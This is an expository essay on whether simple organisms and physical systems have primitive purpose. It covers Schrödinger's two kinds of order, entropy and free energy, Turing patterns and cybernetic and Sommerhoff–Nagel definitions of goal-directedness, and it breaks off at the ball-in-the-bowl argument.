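# Primitive purpose in simple organisms and physical systems, and what Schrödinger's two kinds of order say about it

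## The question and the words it uses

Teleology is the study of ends and goals, and its name comes from *telos*, the Greek word for an end. People act for ends all the time: someone boils water in order to make tea. Philosophers have argued since Plato and Aristotle over whether anything much simpler than a person does the same, and in the twentieth century biologists joined them, when they tried to say what they meant by calling the behaviour of cells and embryos goal-directed. Five cases, from plain physics to one of the simplest forms of life, are enough to lay out most of the argument:

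- sugar spreading through water
- a ball in a bowl
- a candle flame
- a thermostat
- a swimming bacterium

The question is which simple organisms and physical systems, if any, have a primitive purpose. Goal-directedness means tending toward a particular end, though people disagree about what more it requires. Primitive purpose is goal-directedness without awareness, intention or thought, taken as a simpler form of the purpose people have when they act toward a goal.

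### Goal, function, purpose, intention and agency

A goal is the end toward which a process or behaviour heads. For example, the goal of a salmon's homing behaviour is to reach the stream where the fish hatched. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, notes that among biological items, only activities, processes and whole organisms can have goals. We can ask what a stag uses its antlers for, but the antlers do not do anything themselves, so they cannot have a goal.

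Antlers have a function, which is the contribution that a part or trait makes to something larger. The heart's function is to pump blood. Very simple artefacts can have functions too. Tugby, in *Teleology*, mentions the coat peg, which performs a function when someone hangs a coat on it but is far too simple to have a goal. When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha doubts the biology, since the benefit is more likely something such as escape from predators, but accepts that the goal and function can differ. The plankton respond to light, but natural selection favoured the response because of something else that varies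 with light.

"Purpose" is the loosest of the five words. In ordinary use it adds an explanation. When we say that bees huddle to keep warm, we mean that the warmth accounts for the huddling. A river reaches the sea, but no one supposes that it flows in order to get there. Some writers use the word more strictly. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which the animal has a mental representation of the goal, so in his vocabulary "primitive purpose" would be close to a contradiction.

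An intention is a mental state that represents the end in advance and steers the action. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) describes a man who decides to clear the pine cones from his front yard. His mind wanders while he puts on his shoes, he stops for a snack, and a text message diverts him to another chore, but he eventually clears the pine cones because his intention has outlasted the interruptions. Kant took rational action in general to have this form. Baum explains in *Kant on Teleological Thinking and Its Failures* that the person acting has a concept of the result and acts to make it real.

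Agency is the capacity of a system to act for ends that are in some sense its own. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, illustrates it with a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws are enough to predict the cannonball's whole path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but predicting that it will not plummet requires supposing, in effect, that it has a goal. Some researchers in robotics and AI count any system that acts in response to stimuli as an agent. Biologists usually require more. In one typical definition that Ball quotes, an agent must help maintain itself by regulating its structure and activities as conditions change.

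Parts can have functions, but agency belongs to a whole whose activities serve the same goal. Okasha calls this condition unity of purpose and illustrates its absence with an ant that carries a certain liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging helps it survive but its climbing endangers it, so a biologist who treats the infected ant as a single agent with a single goal will misunderstand its behavior.

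### Intrinsic and extrinsic purpose

We can also ask whose purpose the ant's behaviour serves. A thing's purpose is extrinsic when it serves someone or something else, as a knife is for cutting because people want to cut things. It is intrinsic when it serves the thing itself, as feeding serves an animal. The distinction goes back to Plato, who traced the purposes of living things to a divine craftsman who made them after an external model, and Aristotle, who located those purposes inside the organisms.

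Machines are hard to classify. Ball thinks a programmed robot has only a kind of pseudo-agency, because its designer imposes the goal. But Tugby reports that the early theorists of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals) argued that a homing missile is goal-directed because of how it behaves, whatever anyone wants from it. Once launched, it turns when the target turns. Both claims can be true, since a machine's behaviour may be goal-directed even if its purpose is entirely its maker's. Showing that a machine behaves in a goal-directed way therefore doesn't establish that it has a purpose of its own.

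Where guidance comes from is a separate question from what the guided behavior serves. A sea turtle steers by the earth's magnetic field, which lies outside the turtle, but its journey doesn't serve the field.

### Equilibrium, steady state, entropy and free energy

Much of the argument about the simpler cases depends on four terms from physics. One of them, equilibrium, is the state in which a system left alone shows no further overall change. The molecules still move, but their movements cancel out. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger distinguished order that arises from disorder from order that arises from existing order. In *What is Life?* (1944), he gives an example directly relevant to the sugar. He imagines a glass of pure water and a glass of sugared water together in a sealed case at constant temperature. Nothing seems to happen at first, but after a day or so one can see that the pure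 water is slowly evaporating and condensing on the solution, which overflows. The sugar has "reached its aim" of being evenly distributed only when the last of the pure water has gone. Schrödinger uses the word "aim" in passing and does not argue for it.

A steady state also stays constant, but only because energy or matter keeps flowing through it. It can look the same as an equilibrium until the supply stops. A bath with the tap running and the plug out can hold the same level for hours, but it empties when someone turns off the tap. An adult animal is roughly in a steady state, since its weight may hardly vary from month to month although food, water and air pass through it all the time. According to The Information Philosopher, the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy coined the German word *Fliessgleichgewicht* ("flow equilibrium") for this condition in organisms, and "steady state" is its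 later English translation.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what is visible at large scale. The formula is

S = k log W

where S is the entropy, W is the number of arrangements, log is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. In words, entropy is a fixed constant multiplied by the logarithm of the number of ways in which the molecules could be arranged without any visible difference. (Schrödinger writes D, for disorder, in place of W.)

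If we record only whether each of four sugar molecules is in the left or the right half of the glass, there is one way for all four to be on the left and six ways for them to split two and two. With a hundred molecules, there is still only one way for all of them to be on the left, but about 10²⁹ ways for them to split evenly. If all arrangements are equally likely, random motion will spread the sugar evenly and keep it that way, although nothing pushes any molecule toward the emptier side. Entropy uses the logarithm of the number of arrangements for convenience. When two systems are counted together, their numbers of arrangements multiply, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so two identical glasses have twice the entropy of one.

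Entropy can also be measured in a laboratory. When heat is supplied in small reversible steps, the rise in entropy at each step is the heat divided by the absolute temperature at which it enters. Melting a gram of ice at 273 kelvin takes about 334 joules, so its entropy rises by about 1.2 joules per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from fluctuations too small to notice in everyday objects. Organisms do not violate this law, because they are not isolated. According to Schrödinger, an organism keeps its own entropy low by passing the entropy it cannot help producing to its surroundings, chiefly by giving off heat.

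Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work under given conditions. At constant temperature and volume it is

F = U − TS

that is, the total energy U minus the absolute temperature T multiplied by the entropy S. The sea contains an enormous amount of heat, but a ship at the same temperature as the sea cannot run on it. A lump of coal, together with the oxygen to burn it, can drive an engine. Under these conditions a system left to itself moves toward lower free energy, and equilibrium is the state where free energy is at its minimum. Schrödinger later told his critics among the physicists that he would have used this concept had he been writing for them alone. He avoided it because a lay reader was likely to take "free" for an ornament. The "free energy principle", a theory about brains and organisms, concerns a different, statistical quantity with the same name.

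None of these definitions includes a goal. A physicist can predict where the sugar will end up, and explain why, without referring to a goal. People who agree on all the physics still disagree about whether the sugar or the bacterium has an end in any further sense.

### Four answers

On some views, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and even simple physical systems have a little of it. McShea and Babcock hold that a ball in a bowl is slightly goal-directed, since it rolls toward the bottom from wherever it starts and returns to its course after a knock. They consider a dung beetle far more goal-directed. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead went further and held that purpose runs through all of nature.

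Others hold that purpose began with life. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) argue that natural purpose is real in living individuals, though biologists often treat it as a methodological fiction. The philosopher Alvaro Moreno, whose work Ball surveys, similarly argues that self-propelled particles and computer simulations of interacting cells lack true agency because their components have no goals.

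Stricter accounts require representation or mind. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield takes wanting something to be the core of goal-directedness, and Donald Davidson argued that creatures without language have no beliefs or desires. Okasha considers a milder requirement, that the system have an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

Finally, goals may be only a useful way of describing things. According to Breitenbach's *Biological Purposiveness and Analogical Reflection*, Kant held that organisms appear to us as if they were purposively organised. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends simply asking whether treating a thing as a rational agent helps to predict its behaviour.

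The first three answers differ on where the boundary lies, or whether there is only a gradual change, while the fourth makes the boundary depend on the people who draw it. A person can hold different answers about different things. Okasha thinks it likely that some animals really act on mental representations of goals, but suspects that a tadpole's development and a firefly's mating display may have nothing in common except the reaction they provoke in human observers. Examples alone won't settle the question, because the standard counterexamples, as Tugby observes, rest on intuitions about what falls under a concept. One philosopher can therefore see the ball in the bowl as refuting a theory, while another sees it as a modest instance of what the theory describes.

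### Three meanings of "primitive"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "primitive", which can mean an early stage from which full purpose later developed. McShea and Babcock have this meaning in mind when they hope that systems between the non-living and the living will reveal "the seeds of the complex teleology" of present organisms. Supporting such a claim requires showing which systems came first and by what steps the later ones arose from them.

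The word can also mean a lesser degree of the same thing, as a pond holds less water than a lake. Comparing degrees requires a common measure, and McShea and Babcock propose counting a system's nested levels of structure and the different parts and control systems that run side by side. By this count, the ball scores close to zero, the bacterium somewhat higher, and the beetle much higher.

"Primitive" can also mean that something merely resembles purpose, in which case primitive purpose is not a kind of purpose. Woodfield allowed people to extend the idea of a goal, by analogy, to any process whose inner cause is sufficiently like wanting. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who wanted a definition that would cover both organisms and machines, replied that a tadpole's genetic material is not like a desire in any useful sense.

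Arguments go wrong when they start with one of these meanings and finish with another. An early stage of something need not contain a small amount of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), feathers may have spread first because of their role in mating displays, then helped keep animals warm, and only later been used for flight. If so, the first feathered animals need not have been able to fly even slightly. Similarly, the machinery bacteria use to find food could be an ancestor of animal desire without containing any desire.

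The inference fails in the other direction too. A ball in a bowl may score above zero on McShea and Babcock's scale, but it is not an ancestor of any living thing. Even if their scale is sound, how purpose arose would remain an open question, which they present as a subject for research.

Mere resemblance to a capacity is the easiest thing to mistake for a lesser degree of it. Okasha takes from the psychologist Louise Barrett the example of *Portia*, a genus of hunting spiders that reach their prey by long detours. The spider appears to plan, because it seems to study the ground before setting out and loses sight of the prey on the way. Experimenters found that it does no planning and follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by the horizontal lines in its field of vision. It would be just as wrong to conclude that the spider has no goal of any sort, because it does get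 round the obstacles and reach the prey. The four answers differ on whether that is enough for goal-directedness. A proof that a bacterium cannot think does not settle the matter, since primitive purpose by definition does not require thought.

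## Schrödinger's two kinds of order

Sugar spreads evenly through water every time, and a fertile hen's egg, kept warm, develops into a chicken and never into a duck. In *What is Life?*, which grew out of public lectures he gave in Dublin in February 1943, Schrödinger argued that these two regularities have different sources, and that the physics of his day could explain only the first. He was a founder of quantum mechanics and, as he reminded his readers, not a biologist. He wanted to know how physics and chemistry could account for what happens inside a living organism. Purpose was not his subject, despite his remark about the sugar's "aim", but his distinction bears on it because two processes can reach the same end every time for different reasons.

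### Order from disorder

At any temperature above absolute zero, atoms jostle one another at random. A few atoms therefore show no regular behaviour, and regularity appears only in the average over enormous numbers of them. Schrödinger called this "order from disorder".

One of Schrödinger's examples is a tube of oxygen in a magnetic field. Each oxygen molecule is a tiny magnet. The field tends to turn the molecules parallel to itself, while their heat motion keeps knocking them out of line. At any moment slightly more molecules point along the field than against it, and because the tube contains so many, this small surplus produces a steady magnetisation. With only a handful of molecules, the magnetisation would jump about from one second to the next. Doubling the field doubles the magnetisation. Cooling the gas also increases it, because there is less heat motion to disturb the alignment.

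Diffusion works in a similar way. Imagine two thin slices of water side by side, with 1,000 sugar molecules in the left slice and 800 in the right. Every molecule wanders at random, so suppose that in a short time one in ten from each slice crosses the boundary between them. Then 100 molecules move right and 80 move left. The result is a net flow of 20 toward the emptier side, although no individual molecule was more likely to go that way. The flow continues until the slices hold equal numbers. Written as an equation, the law is

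∂p/∂t = D∇²p

where p is the concentration at a point, t is time and D is a constant that depends on how quickly the substance diffuses. In words, the concentration at a point rises if its immediate surroundings are on average more concentrated, and falls if they are less concentrated.

The equation looks exact, but Schrödinger stressed that it is only approximate, because it rests on chance. He gave a simple rule for the size of the error. If a law predicts n molecules in a certain volume, an actual count will typically differ from n by about √n, so the relative error is about

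√n / n = 1/√n

For 100 molecules the error is about 10, or 10 per cent. For a million it is about 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. A teaspoon of sugar contains roughly 7 × 10²¹ molecules, so the error is only about one part in 80 billion. This is why nobody sees dissolved sugar gather again on one side of a glass.

Schrödinger concluded that an organism has to be very large compared with an atom to work reliably. Physicists had already met the same limit when they built extremely light balances to measure weak forces, and the impacts of surrounding molecules made the balances tremble. Sense organs that could respond to a single atom would be useless for the same reason.

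### Why genes do not fit

Schrödinger used evidence from genetics to argue that the order in organisms does not come from large numbers, contrary to what a physicist would expect from the argument so far.

Biologists had used breeding experiments to map the genes along the chromosomes of the fruit fly. Dividing the volume of a chromosome by its number of genes gave a maximum size for a gene, a cube about 30 nanometres across holding at most a few million atoms. X-ray experiments suggested that genes were far smaller. The number of mutations rose in exact proportion to the dose of radiation, which suggested that a single event caused each mutation. From the mutation rate, the physicist Max Delbrück calculated that this event must occur within a region of only about a thousand atoms.

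The square-root rule gives an error of about 3 per cent for a law that rests on a thousand atoms. Even this estimate is too optimistic for a gene, because the rule assumes that the atoms are interchangeable, as in a gas. Each group of atoms in a gene has its own role, and a cell has only one or two copies of the arrangement, so there is almost nothing to average over.

Genes nevertheless last for centuries. Schrödinger's example was the Habsburg lip, a deformity that appears in portraits of the Austrian ruling family from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. Throughout that time the gene responsible was exposed to constant heat motion at body temperature, yet cells copied it accurately from one generation to the next.

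He found the explanation in the quantum theory of the chemical bond. According to this theory a molecule cannot change its shape gradually. The same atoms can often form more than one stable molecule. In propyl alcohol, for instance, the oxygen atom can sit in either of two places, and the results are two different substances. To get from one arrangement to the other, the molecule must pass through arrangements of higher energy, so it stays as it is until heat motion happens to supply enough energy at once. The average waiting time is

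t = τ e^(W/kT)

where W is the height of the energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and kT is the typical energy of heat motion. The constant τ is roughly the time that one vibration of the molecule takes, about 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Because the barrier appears in the exponent, small differences in its height have enormous effects. Schrödinger took his figures from Delbrück:

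| Height of barrier | Average waiting time |
|---|---|
| 30 kT | a tenth of a second |
| 50 kT | 16 months |
| 60 kT | 30,000 years |

On this view, a gene is a large molecule with high energy barriers between its possible arrangements. These barriers make it durable without any averaging. They also explain why mutations are rare and sudden, since a mutation happens when the molecule crosses a barrier.

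### The code-script and the clock

Durability alone would not be enough for heredity. A salt crystal is durable, but it repeats one small pattern, so its structure can specify very little. Schrödinger therefore proposed that the gene is an aperiodic solid, which is as firm as a crystal but has no repeating pattern. He compared an ordinary crystal to wallpaper and the gene to a Raphael tapestry. Even a small aperiodic solid can be arranged in a vast number of ways. The possibilities multiply quickly, as they do in Morse code, where two signs in groups of up to four already make 30 patterns.

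Schrödinger called the arrangement a code-script and thought it contained the whole plan of an organism's development. He wrote that a mind that knew every cause could tell from the chromosomes alone whether an egg would become a hen, a beetle or a woman. He also thought that the chromosomes carry out the plan, comparing them to an architect and builder in one.

In *What Is Life? Revisited*, the philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson (2025) argues that Schrödinger meant the code-script as a set of instructions, as in "the highway code". Nicholson sees its real successor in the idea of a genetic programme that directs development. Readers have often taken the code-script for an early version of the genetic code. In his view this is a mistake, because the genetic code is a cipher, like Morse, that matches groups of DNA bases to the building blocks of proteins.

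Schrödinger used the term "order from order" for orderly events produced by a structure that is already ordered. His model was the clock, which keeps time because of how its maker arranged its wheels. The position of its hands can be predicted without statistics. He admitted that a real clock is never free of chance. Friction turns its motion into heat, which is a statistical process, and physics does not quite exclude the possibility that heat motion will one day drive the clock backward and rewind its spring. But a clock is made of solid parts, and the forces between their atoms are strong enough to hold them in shape at room temperature, so it works almost as it would at absolute zero. Schrödinger concluded that an organism resembles a clock because it too depends on a solid that heat motion can barely disturb. He asked readers to take the comparison "with a very big grain of salt", since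 every cell of the body has its own copy of this solid, and no human craftsman could make anything so fine.

Schrödinger expected the study of organisms to lead to new laws of physics, but he did not think that living things contain a special force. He compared a physicist studying an organism to an engineer who knows only steam engines and is shown an electric motor. The engineer would recognise the copper and iron, and would assume that in this unfamiliar arrangement they worked in a way he had yet to learn, not that a ghost was turning the shaft.

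Nicholson reads Schrödinger as holding that order from disorder is irrelevant to explaining biological order. Schrödinger's own wording is slightly more cautious. He wrote that the most striking features of living matter rest "to a large extent" on order from order, and he never doubted that substances diffuse in a cell as they do in a glass of water. But he denied that averaging over large numbers could explain heredity and development, which he considered central.

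### Negative entropy

The best-known phrase in the book comes from a separate argument, in which Schrödinger set chromosomes aside. Most things left alone soon run down to equilibrium. An organism puts this off for years by eating, drinking and breathing, and he asked what it gains from them. He ruled out matter, since one nitrogen atom is as good as another, and energy, since the energy content of an adult body stays roughly constant.

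His answer was that the organism gets rid of the entropy it produces, and so stays away from the equilibrium that would be its death. Schrödinger also put this the other way round and said that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". If D measures disorder, then 1/D measures order, and Boltzmann's formula becomes

−S = k log(1/D)

so that entropy with a minus sign is itself a measure of order. Animals take in highly ordered compounds as food and return them in a degraded state. Plants can still use some of what animals discard, and they draw most of their own supply from sunlight.

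A rough calculation gives an idea of the quantities. An adult at rest gives off heat at about 100 watts. In a room at 20 °C, which is 293 kelvin, the entropy of the room rises at a rate of

100 watts ÷ 293 kelvin ≈ 0.34 watts per kelvin

or 0.34 joules per kelvin every second. Over a whole day this comes to about 29,500 joules per kelvin, as much as the entropy of 24 kilograms of ice increases when it melts. The estimate counts only heat and ignores what the body exchanges in food, breath and waste. It also includes a small amount of entropy that arises outside the body, as heat passes from warm skin into cooler air.

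Physicists objected to the chapter, and Schrödinger replied in a later note. Francis Simon had pointed out that the argument did not explain why people have to eat complicated organic compounds and cannot live on charcoal. Schrödinger agreed. Charcoal together with the oxygen to burn it is also highly ordered in the physicist's sense, so order alone cannot make something food. He also conceded that the energy in food matters, because the body must replace the heat it gives off and the work it does. For physicists, he would have preferred to use the concept of free energy, which covers both energy and entropy. Nicholson quotes the chemist Linus Pauling, who called the treatment of thermodynamics "vague and superficial".

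The idea was not new either. Schrödinger credited Boltzmann with it, and Nicholson cites a 1928 paper in which Schrödinger's friend, the chemist Frederick Donnan, wrote that "equilibrium is death". The idea also doesn't distinguish living things from nonliving ones, since a candle flame keeps its form while it releases entropy into the room. Schrödinger's only explanation of how an organism maintains its order was that this seemed to be connected with the chromosomes.

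### Self-organisation

Schrödinger assumed that development needs a plan, which the egg must contain from the start. Eight years after his book, the mathematician Alan Turing described a way for a pattern to form without one. He imagined two chemicals that react with each other while they spread through a tissue. In modern notation, with a and h for their concentrations, his equations have the form

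∂a/∂t = f(a, h) + D₁∇²a

∂h/∂t = g(a, h) + D₂∇²h

The last term in each line is ordinary diffusion, as in Schrödinger's equation. The functions f and g give the rates at which the reactions produce or destroy each chemical. Without these reactions, both chemicals would spread out evenly.

The biologists Hans Meinhardt and Alfred Gierer showed in 1972 how such a system can produce spots and stripes. One chemical, the activator, promotes its own production and that of a second chemical, the inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. The activator spreads slowly and the inhibitor quickly. If one place happens to have slightly more activator than its neighbours, it makes still more, and a peak begins to grow. It also makes more inhibitor, but much of this spreads away and prevents other peaks from forming close by. Further off, where there is less inhibitor, another peak can start. The tissue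 ends up with regularly spaced peaks, although it began almost uniform and nothing in it specified where they would form.

Computer simulations of such systems closely reproduce the rosettes of a jaguar and the stripes of a pufferfish. This resemblance does not prove that the animals form their markings in the same way, and for decades the theory had little direct support. It suffered a setback in the 1980s, when researchers found that the stripes of the early fruit-fly embryo come from a complicated sequence of gene activity. Since about 2010, however, biologists have identified activators and inhibitors in several tissues. The ridges on the roof of a mammal's mouth, for example, appear to depend on two proteins, the activator fibroblast growth factor and the inhibitor Sonic hedgehog. Nicholson expects that most patterns in embryos will turn out to involve three or more substances, often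 along with networks of genes.

Turing's patterns belong to a wider class that the chemist Ilya Prigogine named dissipative structures, which last only as long as energy or matter flows through them. Whirlpools, tornadoes and candle flames are other examples. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, chemicals mixed in a dish produce travelling waves of concentration until they run out. Prigogine received the 1977 Nobel Prize for explaining how such patterns arise and remain stable far from equilibrium.

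Prigogine distinguished his subject from the order that Boltzmann had explained, which Schrödinger called order from disorder. According to Nicholson, Prigogine introduced the term "dissipative structures" partly to mark this contrast, and preferred to speak of "order through fluctuations". The two kinds of order differ in what happens to small chance deviations. In the tube of oxygen they cancel out, and the more molecules there are, the less any deviation matters. In a layer of liquid that we heat from below, they can grow. If the heating is gentle, heat passes upward through still liquid and any slight stirring dies away. Above a certain threshold, the stirring grows until the whole layer circulates in regular cells. These cells disappear when we turn off the heat, whereas sugar stays evenly spread without a supply of energy.

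### A meaning that came later

Many readers now believe that Schrödinger's "order from disorder" referred to self-organisation. Nicholson traces this belief to Eric Schneider, who wrote about the thermodynamics of ecosystems and published a short letter on Schrödinger in *Nature* in 1987. Nicholson did not find the idea in earlier books on the thermodynamics of life. Schneider and Kay (1995) state the idea at greater length in *Order from disorder*. They credit Schrödinger with discovering that life depends on two fundamental processes. The first is order from order, which the gene produces. The second is order from disorder, and they describe Schrödinger's account of it as an equally important attempt to link biology with thermodynamics.

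Schrödinger's text supports Nicholson. When Schrödinger names the two principles, he identifies order from disorder with the "statistical mechanism" of ordinary physics in order to argue that laws of this type will not be enough to explain living matter. His chapter on negative entropy does not support Schneider and Kay either, because it describes an organism that takes its order from food and sunlight, which are already ordered.

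Schneider and Kay's thesis does not depend on whether they are right about Schrödinger. They start from an apparent conflict between two nineteenth-century theories: Boltzmann's thermodynamics describes a world that decays toward disorder, whereas Darwin's theory describes organisms that have become more complex and specialised over time. They reply that nature is full of coherent structures that exist at some distance from equilibrium, including convection cells (the circulating patterns in heated liquid), chemical reactions whose products speed up their own production, and living things. If so, the growth of biological order is one case of a widespread natural process, and the thermodynamics of systems away from equilibrium is the right tool for studying it. Nicholson accepts a good deal of this. He calls the cell a dissipative structure and notes that several of its parts, including the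 spindle that separates the chromosomes when a cell divides, also assemble themselves as dissipative structures. Because the thesis applies to both a cell and a candle flame, it is less useful for telling them apart.

The meaning of the phrase has since become even less clear. In *Schrödinger's "What is Life?" at 75*, the physicist Phillips (2021) gives a sympathetic reading of the book. He illustrates order from disorder with diffusion, as Schrödinger did, but also counts Turing's patterns as a subtler example. He classes the order that cells create by using chemical energy as order from order, whereas Schneider and Kay would class it as order from disorder.

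### Why life needs both

Nicholson thinks that each of Schrödinger's principles captures something true about organisms, though neither does so quite as he supposed.

Schrödinger was right that parents pass on order to their offspring, and that an aperiodic molecule carries much of it. But Nicholson argues that he overstated the gene's role. DNA does nothing until the proteins of a working cell act on it, and its durability also depends heavily on proteins that find and correct copying errors. Besides DNA, a new cell has to inherit membranes and many internal structures ready-made, because these grow by adding material to existing ones. Nicholson agrees with the philosopher Lenny Moss that "order from order" is a good description of the cell as a whole, but not of any one part of it.

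Order from disorder matters more in biology than Schrödinger allowed. Natural selection is a statistical process. Nobody can predict which individual will survive, but the average effect of an advantage on a large population is predictable. Similarly, the biologist Paul Weiss pointed out in 1973 that one can map in advance which region of an early embryo will form the heart or the brain, although the individual cells within those regions take different routes in every embryo. On single cells, however, Nicholson largely agrees with Schrödinger. Many important molecules in a cell are too few for averaging to work, and a bacterium usually has only one copy of its DNA. Chance can therefore make genetically identical cells differ, by making their genes active at slightly different times and rates.

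The fruit fly shows how the two kinds of order can work together. Before fertilisation, the mother places the instructions for a protein called Bicoid at one end of the egg. This is order from order, since the position comes from the structure of the mother's body. The embryo makes Bicoid at that end, and the molecules spread by random motion and gradually break down, so their concentration falls by the same proportion over each equal distance along the embryo. Phillips uses this gradient as his biological example of order from disorder. Genes then switch on or off according to the local concentration, and their activity leads to the stripes that caused trouble for Turing's theory. Nicholson cites the stripes as a case that order from order explains best, but he and Phillips are describing different steps of one process.

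Nicholson concludes that life needs order from order to reproduce, that order from disorder helps sustain it from day to day, and that long-term evolution needs both. By this point in his argument, however, he uses "order from disorder" to include self-organisation as well as statistical averaging. Schrödinger meant only averaging, which explains the Bicoid gradient and the predictable effects of selection in large populations. Averaging does not explain how a cell maintains its internal structure, which depends on a continual supply of energy.

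## Defining goal-directedness by behaviour

Schrödinger's model of order from order was a clock. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move toward any final position. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow therefore denied that a clock's behaviour is purposeful, although its maker built it for a purpose. They wanted to define purpose by what a thing does, regardless of what it is made of. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

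### Purpose as the correction of error

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked for purpose only in active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. A stone in flight is passive, because its energy comes from the thrower. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer could interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, but a gun does not, because it works just as well when fired at random.

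They were most interested in negative feedback, in which a system responds to the gap between its present state and its goal by acting to narrow it. The usual example is a thermostat, though their essay does not mention one. The device is old. According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, the scholar Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc wrote in 1624 that the inventor Cornelis Drebbel had made a furnace that would keep its fire at any desired heat.

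A thermostat set to 20 °C contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools to 19.5 °C, the strip closes an electrical contact and the heating comes on. At 20.5 °C the contact opens and the heating stops. If someone leaves a window open, the heating runs for longer. The temperature controls the heating, which in turn changes the temperature. If the contact were wired the wrong way round, the heating would come on when the room was too warm and make it warmer still, which is positive feedback.

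Critics of teleology had long objected that it makes a future event cause a present one. Negative feedback avoids this problem because the system responds to a present error, such as the gap between a room's current temperature and the thermostat's setting. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between determinism and teleology as they defined it.

They also used the idea to explain a medical symptom. A machine that corrects its course too strongly overshoots its target, turns back, and overshoots by more on the other side. Similarly, patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have a steady hand at rest, but when they lift a glass of water the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. The three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movements. Their scheme also covered simpler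 organisms. An amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be, but both correct their course as they go. The definition does not require awareness or thought, so an amoeba would have a primitive purpose under it.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the definitions far too loose. The essay counts any change of an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so even a motionless object "behaves" when other things move around it. "Correlation" may mean only that two things stand in some relation to each other. A stray firework that hits a chimney would therefore fit the definitions, because it supplies its own energy and ends its flight in a definite spatial relation to the chimney. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing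 in human purposes.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener answered Taylor's objections with the example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were steering it instead of a human driver. Perhaps it would make none if the only aim is to predict where the car will go. But Taylor held that purpose requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though the agent need not be conscious of either. On that view, the human driver has a purpose and the mechanical controls do not, even if the two cars take the same path.

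### Persistence and plasticity

Unlike the torpedo, the firework does not correct its course if a gust of wind blows it away from the chimney. In 1950 the theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff based a stricter definition on this kind of difference, and Ernest Nagel later developed the definition. Their two tests were plasticity, which is reaching the same end from many starting points, and persistence, which is returning to the path toward that end after a disturbance.

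To state the criterion exactly, we need a set of starting states S, a set of disturbances D, and an end state G. A system is directed toward G, relative to S and D, if it meets two conditions:

1. Plasticity: from every state in S, the system reaches G if nothing disturbs it.
2. Persistence: if any disturbance in D knocks the system off its course or out of G, it still goes on to reach G.

S has to include states other than G, and D has to include disturbances that divert the system. Otherwise a rock that never moves would qualify as goal-directed.

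Nagel put the second condition in terms of a system's parts. A change in one variable would by itself take the system out of G, but a change in another variable compensates for it. On a cold night, for example, a room loses more heat through its walls, and the temperature would leave the range around 20 °C if the heating did not increase to make up for the loss. A thermostat can compensate for a cold night or an open window but not for a power cut, so its D is limited. Nagel accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees, which depend on how wide a range of changes a system can compensate for.

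A plastic system must also be persistent if its next step depends only on its present state and a disturbance merely shifts it from one state in S to another. The disturbed system is then in the same position as one starting out in that state. Persistence is a separate requirement only when the disturbance changes the system itself, as when a dog injures a leg and still reaches its food by limping.

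Some behaviour that looks purposeful is not persistent. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the example of a snake striking at a frog. The strike is so fast that signals about the frog's movements probably cannot reach the snake's muscles in time to alter it. They still called the strike purposeful, although elsewhere in the essay they wrote that all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two claims by distinguishing a signal that only starts a movement from one that guides it throughout. A much simpler object that meets both conditions causes more trouble for the criterion than the snake does.

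### The ball in the bowl

Imagine a ball in a smooth bowl with a single lowest point. The air, or perhaps oil in the bowl, resists its motion with a force proportional to its speed. If we ignore the ball's spin and measure height from the bottom of the bowl, the ball's energy is

E = ½mv² + mgh

where m is its mass, v its speed, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The first term is energy of motion and the second is energy of height. As the ball rolls down, the second turns into the first, and as it climbs the other side, the first turns back into the second. Resistance steadily removes energy from the total:

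dE/dt = −cv²

where c is a positive constant. In words, the energy falls whenever the ball is moving and never rises. The ball cannot come to rest on the slope, because gravity would start it moving again. The only place where it can stay still is the bottom, so that is where it settles.

The ball cannot leave the bowl if its energy is below mgH, where H is the height of the rim. S is therefore every combination of position and speed with less energy than that, and D is every knock that leaves the energy below the same limit. For a bowl 10 centimetres deep, the limit allows any speed up to about 1.4 metres per second at the bottom. From infinitely many starting states, and after infinitely many different knocks, the ball ends up at G. This leads to an awkward argument:

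1. Any system that meets the criterion has a goal.
2. The ball in the bowl meets the criterion.
3. Therefore the ball has a goal.

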